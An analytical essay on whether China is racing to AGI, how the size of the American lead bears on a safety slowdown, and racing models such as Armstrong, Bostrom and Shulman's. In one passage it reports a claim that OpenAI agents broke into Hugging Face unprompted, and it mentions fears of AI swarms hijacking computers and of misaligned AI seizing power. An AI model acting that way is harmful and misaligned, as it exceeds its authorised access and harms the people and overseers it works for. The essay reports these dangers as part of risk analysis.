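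Forecasts of which country will reach AGI first assume that both are trying to. Most projections of the American lead extend the recent pace of Chinese companies, which a national effort could change quickly. If the largest Chinese training run uses 10% of the country's AI chips, and the government then puts half of all the chips into one project, that project would have five times as much compute. This increase would equal about 12 months of growth if leading developers use five times as much compute each year, while most measured gaps between the two countries are four to eight months. In practice the gain would be smaller, because many of the chips are poorly suited to training and other teams would lose theirs.

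Evidence that Beijing isn't racing is only partly reassuring for the United States, because China may be able to speed up. Its models have stayed within months of American ones without a national effort. For example, a forecaster might give China a 15% chance of being first without such an effort and 35% with one. If there is a 20% chance that the effort starts in time, China's overall chance is 19%, and clear signs of an effort would nearly double it.

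### AGI in Chinese policy documents

China's national policy documents rarely mention AGI, as Brookings researcher Kyle Chan pointed out in a February 2026 newsletter reproduced on the site Personal Learnings. The country's 2017 AI plan refers to AGI once, in a phrase about mathematical models and theories. The government's 2024 work report included the "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy, and the State Council issued detailed guidelines for it in August 2025, but the initiative makes no direct reference to AGI. Xi Jinping didn't mention AGI at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 either.

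China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, mentions AGI but sets no date or budget for pursuing it. In the translation by EUCLERA, a legal project hosted in Austria, the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* promises that the government will encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The next chapter covers AI+, the push to use AI across the economy, and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritizing broad deployment over an exclusive focus on frontier research.

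Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, treating the 2017 reference as too minor to count. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Johanna Costigan notes there that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI, so AGI is apparently a long-term interest and not a task for this year.

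Even the one mention is ambiguous, because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a tool with many uses that need not match human intelligence. Costigan prefers the second meaning. But *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial general intelligence", so at least some official translators chose the more ambitious meaning.

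The Politburo first used the term AGI in 2023. A few months later, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained it as AI that can do multiple tasks, and said it was still at an early stage. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 over whether China is racing to AGI, treats that article as the official clarification and concludes that the sceptic, who doubts China is racing, has the better case.

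*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, disagrees. It argues that Beijing sees adoption and frontier research as supporting each other, with adoption bringing economic growth and political legitimacy, and breakthroughs giving China control over core technology. It cites Xi's April 2025 call to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI, as well as the AI+ milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

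The passages Jamestown quotes don't fully support its title. The ones from AI+ are about scientific models, AI agents and companies built around AI, and none mentions AGI. Jamestown also acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term in a 2018 speech it considers a blueprint for AGI.

Its evidence from local governments is stronger. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two national ministries supported a new institute for general AI. In 2023, the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", a phrase the national government used almost word for word three years later. AGI has therefore moved from city policy into national policy. But according to ChinaTalk, the details of the local plans mostly covered uses such as healthcare, public services and self-driving cars.

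Adoption could also be a route to AGI. In a paper on Wuhan, CSET argues that exposing AI to real-world problems supports China's progress towards general AI. If that is right, some of Beijing's spending on adoption also goes towards AGI.

### What Chinese companies want

The companies are much more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie of Zhipu said his company aimed "to lead the world". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued in early 2025 that AGI would create the world's largest industry, since wages make up half of global GDP. That September, he called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

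Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the most powerful AI was "far from AGI", and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI had moved away from building its own large foundation models. Talk of AGI helps companies in both China and America recruit researchers and raise money. A company can also sincerely want to build AGI without expecting to be first.

Limited funding was once a good reason to doubt these ambitions. In early 2025, Alibaba planned to spend $52.4 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent $206 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times Alibaba's planned annual spending. DeepSeek had no outside investors, and Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns.

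Investors have since become more willing to fund DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) described the company's October fundraising as one of the largest private rounds for any AI company. Tencent's support suggests that a private company, rather than the state, is paying for much of DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI.

ChinaTalk's sceptic also argued that China had enough chips for several very large clusters but had scattered them among small, often underused ones, because no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together. That argument is weaker now because Huawei can't meet demand for its AI chips, and developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have complained about a lack of compute. Companies may now be spending little on giant clusters more because they can't buy enough chips than because they don't want to build them.

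### State money and control

China's early state programmes were far too small for a race to AGI. The government spent about $300 million on an AI "megaproject" that funded dozens of small research projects. A later funding round from the industry ministry listed AGI as a focus, in the same category as humanoid robots and the metaverse, but described data centres with just 1,024 AI chips.

Chinese state funding for AI has grown. In January 2025, the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of AI support over five years, though this also covers robotics, new materials and biological manufacturing. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips. The state has also put $47 billion into the third round of its main chip fund. Chips and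 data centres are useful for AGI, but China would want them for its economy and armed forces anyway, so this spending doesn't show whether it is trying to reach AGI first.

In the five-year plan, the government also promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and research partners in state-funded projects. A government running a single crash programme would do nearly the opposite. The Chinese government steers companies mainly through incentives, such as a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids, and electricity subsidies for data centres that use Chinese chips.

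The Chinese government has also been willing to slow companies down. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before opening it to the public. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably have allowed the release sooner, although China's priorities may have changed since then.

### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay in The Wire China. They argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers don't expect AGI soon, and that China's leaders haven't made it a national priority. They think the real race is among American companies, and that these companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

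American officials and companies talk as if there were a race. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that proposal but conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They published this in October 2026, after China had released its new five-year plan.

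It is fair to call the AGI race a fiction if that means a race between two governments that are both determined to build AGI first. The term doesn't describe the companies well, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are pursuing the same goal as OpenAI and trail it by months. If they stay only a few months behind, China could come close to reaching AGI first without its government ever formally making that a goal.

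Anthropic sees China as a serious rival. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other American AI leaders warned that Chinese AI threatened the United States, while also calling for an overall slowdown in AI development, according to *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that democracies need better models than China's to prevail.

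That argument is about what China could do with powerful AI, so it doesn't depend on Beijing aiming for AGI. In the less favourable of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China stays slightly behind and makes up for it by adopting AI faster. This is close to what the adoption-first reading of Chinese policy would predict.

Chinese leaders could change their minds. Krejsa, a speaker on a panel described by AEI, said that in Xi's place they would find even a small American lead "nearly intolerable", given what American companies predict for AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in "The Free World Must Prevail" that the contest could look very different if the Communist Party mobilised for AGI. China carried out a similar mobilisation with "two bombs, one satellite", which gave it nuclear weapons and a space programme. Xi has praised that model in general terms, but ChinaTalk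 found in 2025 that he had not applied it to AGI.

### Signs of a national AGI effort

A small Manifold market on whether China's leaders will commit to AGI before 2027 gives a useful list of five signs, and it resolves "yes" only if at least three are clearly present.

| Sign | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An official national AGI goal with a rough timeline | The five-year plan mentions AGI but sets no target |
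| Three speeches or articles in which top leaders treat AGI as likely and strategically transformative | No clear public example |
| A national AGI programme or coordinating body | None announced; the Beijing institute is closest, but the city led its creation |
| An official policy on the risks of AGI in particular | Known plans mostly concern AI safety in general |
| A huge mobilisation of money, companies or computing power, justified by AGI | The $295 billion network has no known AGI justification |

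None of the five is clearly present, so the 40% price from December 2025 now looks much too high.

Leaders' speeches have become more ambitious about AI as a whole. Ma (2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*) took Xi's attendance at the World AI Conference in July as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. But the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported his message as one of "human wisdom and international consensus" (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). Speeches at international conferences are weak evidence because a government racing to AGI would have good reason to sound cooperative.

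The same problem affects most of Manifold's list. A secret project would produce no speeches or official targets, so physical signs may be more useful.

The clearest sign that China is trying to reach AGI first would be thousands of advanced chips moving from competing companies to one training project. The five-year plan includes a national network for sharing computing power, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium explains in DigiChina that its purpose is to send work to underused data centres. Chips scattered across the country are poorly suited to one huge training run. The plan's promise of feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters is more relevant, because such a cluster could support one. So far, effort is spreading across more companies. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the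 tech industry have started developing their own models.

Beijing has restricted travel by leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to go abroad. Two weeks earlier, China had introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

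These limits show that Beijing regards AI researchers as a strategic asset, but it could have imposed them without aiming for AGI. Officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo. China has also long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state companies, according to the Korean news site inews24. It would be a stronger sign of a secret project if the restrictions covered whole research teams or if researchers suddenly stopped publishing.

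A government racing to AGI would have little reason to let its companies give their best models to American rivals, yet the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Chinese developers said they felt no government pressure to close their models, although other reports said Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones (Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Such restrictions would also make it harder for outsiders to measure how far behind China is.

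## Does a wide or a narrow American lead make a safety slowdown easier?

A safety slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly to leave time for safety and security work. A wide lead over China would make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, because Chinese developers would need longer to catch up. A narrow lead may make a joint slowdown easier. Today's gap is a poor basis for judging either case, because a slowdown could change how fast China progresses.

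### Time to spend on safety

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

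Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes for by 2028, could allow that delay. The lead of four to eight months that most evaluators measured in 2026 would probably be too short, unless China slowed down too.

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic also argues that a wide American lead reduces the pressure to neglect safety. If Chinese models are close behind, companies in both countries may release new models without careful testing, and governments may avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when America has a large lead, because the lead gives America more influence over how others build AI.

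Anthropic also prefers an American lead because it considers American companies' safety practices better. It says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. That test measured resistance to misuse, and a model that refuses malicious requests could still be hard to control.

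The length of a slowdown matters less than how developers use it, according to the forum post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*. A company that puts 10% of its research into safety for six months does the equivalent of 0.6 months of full-time safety work. One that puts in 50% for three months does the equivalent of 1.5 months, and could do even more by using its AI models for the safety research.

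Anthropic, Amodei's company, would benefit from a slowdown that preserved the current ranking of AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

### How a margin buys safety

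*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the argument that a lead reduces corner-cutting. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

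Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin *m*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *m*, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s* × (1 − enmity). Cutting corners therefore pays only if:

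*s* − *m* > *s* × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to *s* > *m* / enmity

The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't provoke the second team, which is *m* / enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This table gives the resulting chance of avoiding a disaster:

| Leader's margin | Enmity of 0.4 | Enmity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

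Until safety reaches its maximum, doubling the lead or halving enmity doubles the leader's safety. A policy that doubled both the lead and enmity would therefore leave safety unchanged. Tighter export controls, for example, might widen the American lead but also make China more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology or merging projects, and either would probably narrow the lead.

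In this model, safety depends on the gap between the top two teams, and in late 2026 both are American. A wide lead over China does little for safety if a second American company is close behind the first.

The paper assumes every team has the same enmity, but its reasoning still applies if enmity varies. Suppose the leading American company is 0.05 ahead of an American rival, with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese company, with an enmity of 0.8. Its lead over the Chinese company would allow a safety level of 50%, but its lead over the American rival allows only 25%. A wider lead over China wouldn't raise the safety level until the American companies agreed to stop racing each other.

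### Why a narrow lead might work better

A company with a wide lead could also choose not to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: wanting the rewards sooner, ignoring harm to others, and competing with rivals. A wide lead mainly reduces the competition, so a company that was impatient or thought the danger was small could keep going at full speed even without a close rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

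In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found conditions in which rivals slow down together without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The two economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

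Both firms race when the risk is low, and either racing or restraint is possible when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium, but racing forever is not, because at least one firm would do better by changing its strategy.

In the restrained equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The firms pause together only when they are level and not too far beyond what is safe. If countries behaved this way, China would join an American pause only after catching up.

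Parity isn't enough without fear of a disaster. From the model's formulas, two level firms at the edge of what is safe earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing if:

yearly risk of disaster from racing > (1 − relative speed of safety) × yearly profit growth from racing

If safety advances at half the top speed of development and racing makes profits grow by 30% a year, both firms in this model would earn more by racing whenever the risk is below about 15% a year, however close they are to each other. Governments might slow down at a lower risk because they also care about harm to their citizens, while the firms count only lost profits.

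*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a disaster would harm every player equally, so the size of the harm doesn't affect whether a player waits or deploys. The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause can lower the risk. Closely matched rivals therefore have a reason to hold back only if they think doing so makes a disaster less likely.

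*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a similar race between two states. Each state chooses between using a new technology now and waiting until it understands the technology better. A state that acts now can use a safer version or a more powerful one. Choosing the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too.

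The trailing state waits if the two states are only moderately hostile or if it has little chance of winning, and the risk is then lower than in a close race. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck won't risk cheating if they are likely to get caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is only a little behind may see cheating as the only way to win.

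China could be in that position if it is four to eight months behind. In that case, a much wider American lead or no lead at all would be safer than the current lead, and a slightly wider one might not help. Whether China is in that position depends heavily on how hostile the two governments are to each other. In this model, more hostility either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

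*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a follower takes more risks. In the experiment, people who fell behind in a simplified AI race made more unsafe choices. Unsafe choices were common even when the risk to the player could reach 90%. A government has far more to lose than a player in an experiment, so the result is weak evidence about China.

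A state that fears permanent domination could also attack the leader's data centres. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals for using the threat of such attacks to sustain cooperation between the United States and China. The threat might restrain both sides while they are close. But if one side were about to pull far ahead, the other might decide to attack before it was too late. Trying to build a wide lead could also make the other side speed up, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues about racing in general.

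### Does it help to know the gap?

Better information about who is ahead can make a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and their capabilities vary by up to twice the advantage that a team gains by dropping all precautions. The chance of a disaster is then:

- zero if neither team knows either capability
- 33% if each team knows only its own
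- 42% if both capabilities are public.

Teams that learn they are close to each other take more risks. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Trager co-wrote, points out that teams may instead learn they are far apart and so compete less. It finds that public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small advantage in performance makes winning much more likely.

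Misjudging the gap can also raise the risk. Trager (2024) warns in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. The American government could make this mistake if it relied on an estimate from just after a strong Chinese release such as Kimi K3, when the gap tends to look smallest. It would then have more reason to reject a slowdown.

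Fudenberg and Koh found that an agreed slowdown is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

### The gap during a slowdown

In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that the important question for pacing is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress depends on American chips and models, which the United States could try to cut off. They focused particularly on distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to curb.

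Suppose Chinese developers are nine months from today's best American level at their current pace. American companies then stop improving their models, and the loss of American inputs reduces the Chinese pace by 40%. Chinese developers now need 15 months:

9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15

Cutting off China's access to American inputs gives the United States six more months for safety work, even if American models don't improve. If Chinese progress didn't slow, American companies would have only the original nine months.

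American companies could stay ahead for longer by slowing down without stopping. The table shows how long China would take to draw level, with the American pace as a percentage of China's pace before the slowdown:

| American pace during the slowdown | China keeps its pace | China's pace drops by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 months | 15 months |
| 30% | 13 months | 30 months |
| 60% | 22.5 months | never |

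In the last case, both countries progress at the same reduced speed, so China doesn't get any closer. A modest slowdown might therefore not shrink the American lead, if the cut-off worked.

The 40% drop is only an assumption. A rough comparison comes from the earlier model of a steady five-month gap, in which Chinese developers progress at half the American pace on their own and copy the rest. In that model, if American development stopped, China would catch up in about seven months with copying and 10 without it. Copying helps most while the gap is wide, so the United States would gain most by strengthening its defences against copying before it slowed down.

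Theft could erase even a wide American lead. Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that American developers aren't on course to keep out a determined state, and argues that a slowdown would give them time to improve their security. They would be most exposed at the start of the slowdown, before they had made those improvements.

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its advantage in compute matters more than its lead of a few months. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. With equally good models, the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast, so if China caught up during a slowdown, American companies could pull ahead again. By the same reasoning, an American company could cut its research compute by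 about 70%, to the Chinese company's level (1 / 3.5 = 29%), and still do research just as fast as the Chinese company.

Matching China's research speed would preserve the lead only if China couldn't also copy American work. But the United States would still have far more compute for putting AI to use. If China has one unit of compute and spends half on research, an American company can match that with half a unit of America's nine. The United States would then have 17 times as much left for running models:

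(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

If three American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would still be 15 to one. With the five-to-one national advantage that Asialink's figures imply, the ratio would be seven to one. All these ratios depend on export controls continuing to work.

Slowing down may also cause less delay than it seems, because careful development could prevent some setbacks. Parrack notes that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 because of failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

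### Slowing down alone or by agreement

The AI 2040 project, which proposes ways to manage the arrival of AI smarter than humans, calls a slowdown without China the "Domestic-first Plan A". American companies would agree to slow down together even if no deal with Beijing were possible. The size of their lead over China would limit how long they could do so without losing it. The agreement would also address the problem in the model of Armstrong and colleagues where the leading American company's closest rival is also American.

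Amodei's plan has a similar domestic step, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help. His other steps are to place outside evaluators inside companies, which Anthropic has begun to do, and to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. In his November essay, he says Washington should pursue safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. He doesn't want the United States to trade away its lead, and he rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

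Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would require the United States to give up much of its lead if carried out in full. The United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than Kokotajlo and colleagues would otherwise expect it. In the *AI 2040* scenario, developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Each country can destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the agreement.

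This plan depends on verification. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a system in which chip factories would sell only to licensed customers and both countries would take part in inspections. Customer records and the huge power demand of data centres would help inspectors find chips already in use. The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

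The missing 1.5% could still matter. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China and the two have nearly all the world's chips, that 1.5% would equal 15% of China's stock. A secret Chinese project of that size would worry Washington less if the United States had a wide lead, because the project would have further to go. But China would then have more to fear from a secret American project, which would start ahead. At parity, each side would have about the same reason to fear cheating, which might make equal terms easier to accept.

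A wide lead also gives Washington more to offer. Sharing American research would save China about two years if China were 24 months behind, but only a few months if the two countries were nearly level. However, the American government might see little reason to share anything if it were that far ahead, and China would have little reason to make concessions in return if it expected to catch up soon.

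The case for a wide lead is stronger if the United States cannot reach a deal with China, as long as American companies can make binding agreements with one another and keep their models secure. It is also stronger if China depends heavily on American inputs, because the United States can then lengthen its lead by cutting them off. The case for a narrow lead requires that both governments fear a disaster and can check each other's chips. It is stronger still if trying to build a wide lead would make China more hostile or lead it to cut corners to catch up.

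## Do the forecasts support racing or cooperating?

Forecasts of who will reach AGI first don't by themselves support either racing or cooperating. Most favour the United States, but people cite the American lead as a reason both to speed up and to slow down. To choose a policy, a government also has to judge how much worse it would be for China to be first, whether the winner would stay ahead, and how much racing would raise the risk of a catastrophe.

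### One lead, opposite policies

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing because he thought the US lead was insecure. He wrote in 2024 that China "isn't at all out of the game yet" and that the free world's survival was at stake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a narrow lead can instead make restraint more likely, because rivals who fear a disaster may pause together once neither is ahead.

A wide American lead can also be used to argue for either slowing down or racing. Parrack thinks America's advantage in compute gives it room to slow down. Trump says that America is ahead and will stay ahead, and in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*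 (2026) reports an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China's chip industry was probably "many years behind" and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

According to Chow, Washington faced three policy questions when the lead seemed to shrink to weeks in July 2026. They were how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI, and none was about slowing down.

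### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to get AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals.

The clearest official example is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls an American victory "imperative". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first, although Amodei now also wants a slowdown. OpenAI has cited the race with China in arguing against rules on the use of copyrighted material. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, covered both halves of the definition when he stressed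 the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

The argument for racing needs four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to dominate the world.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is racing too, or probably will.

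The odds that America will reach AGI first matter mainly because they limit how much racing could raise them. A country that already has an 85% chance of being first can gain at most 15 percentage points by racing.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the American government values an American first AGI at 1, a Chinese one at 0.6 and a catastrophe at 0. If A is the chance that America is first and C is the value of China being first, then:

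expected value = (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (A + (1 − A) × C)

Without racing, America has an 85% chance of being first and the risk of catastrophe is 10%:

0.90 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6) = 0.846

Racing raises America's chance to 93%, which makes the expression in brackets 0.972. The two policies are equally good when the risk under racing is about 13%, because 0.87 × 0.972 is also about 0.846. Racing is therefore the better policy only if it adds less than about three percentage points of risk.

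These inputs are invented, so it helps to change them one at a time:

| Change to the example | Most extra risk that racing can add and still pay |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points |
| China being first is worth 0.9 | 0.7 points |
| China being first is worth 0.2 | 6.1 points |
| China being first is as bad as a catastrophe | 7.7 points |
| Racing raises America's chance from 85% to only 87% | 0.8 points |
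| Racing raises America's chance from 50% to 58% | 3.5 points |
| Racing raises America's chance from 50% to 70% | 8.2 points |
| The risk of catastrophe starts at 30% | 2.3 points |

America's starting odds of reaching AGI first have little effect on how much extra risk is worth taking to improve them. Raising those odds by eight points justifies 3.0 points of extra risk if America starts at 85%, and 3.5 points if it starts at 50%. Two people who disagree about who is ahead could therefore still agree on whether to race. A forecast of how much racing would change the odds would be more useful, but nobody appears to have published one.

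The example also assumes that the risk of catastrophe is the same whichever country reaches AGI first. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers take less care over safety. If the risk were 20% if China got there first and 10% if the United States did, the limit would rise from 3.0 to 3.5 points.

### How much worse would it be if China were first?

The value of 0.6 depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be and how likely China would be to become dominant if it were first. Suppose lasting Chinese dominance is worth 0.2, and China being first without dominating anyone is worth 1, the same as an American victory. A 50% chance of dominance then gives 0.6. If the chance is only 10%, the value rises to 0.92, and racing is worthwhile only if it adds no more than 0.6 percentage points of risk.

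People who expect dominance argue that AGI could do most labour and speed up technological progress, and that the resulting economic superiority would become military superiority. Rendall and colleagues cite several reasons for doubt. Spies could soon erase the advantage, new ideas would still have to go through procurement and production, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If the lead is still the four to eight months that most evaluators measured in 2026, the winner would have to achieve dominance within that time, unless automated research widened the lead first.

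Bayesian Investor's *Beating China to ASI* (2025), a blog post about artificial superintelligence, asks how much worse a Chinese victory would be if the technology obeyed at least one person. The answer changes with the scenario:

- If one person uses the AI to take over the world, that person's character matters more than their nationality. The blogger thinks leaders differ far more within each country than between the two.
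- If several projects reach similar abilities, being first brings no lasting advantage.
- If attack ads come to decide elections, the blogger would slightly prefer China to be first, because its government is less vulnerable to them.
- If AI leaves both governments much as they are, the blogger clearly prefers America. But this seems to them the least likely scenario.

The blogger only slightly prefers that America be first. That conclusion depends on generous assumptions, such as that most leaders who are not psychopaths would use near-absolute power mainly to help people. Someone who trusts institutions more than leaders would probably give more weight to America's courts and elections, and so put a lower value on China being first. A Chinese official could make the same calculation but put a higher value on China being first than on America being first.

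### How much does racing add to the risk?

*Against racing to AGI* lists five catastrophes, each of which would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad:

- AI systems with the wrong goals seize power.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until they cause a collapse.
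- People gradually hand over power to AI systems until they can't take it back.

The paper argues that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Small increases in each can therefore add up. If five such dangers each have an independent 2% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. If racing raises each chance to 3%, the total becomes 14.1%. This 4.5-point increase exceeds the three-point limit in the example.

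Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers: a rival could win the race, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of AI. They argue that any analysis that ignores loss of control is badly incomplete, because losing control could threaten humanity's survival. They also describe several ways a race could make war more likely. It could push countries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. It could also make a government fear that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. That fear, even if mistaken, could make the government quicker to attack in a crisis.

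Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI development would also slow safety research, because researchers need to study frontier models and can use them as assistants. This is a good reason to think that racing adds less risk than its critics expect, but the benefit depends on companies using the models for safety research. OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher, then disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

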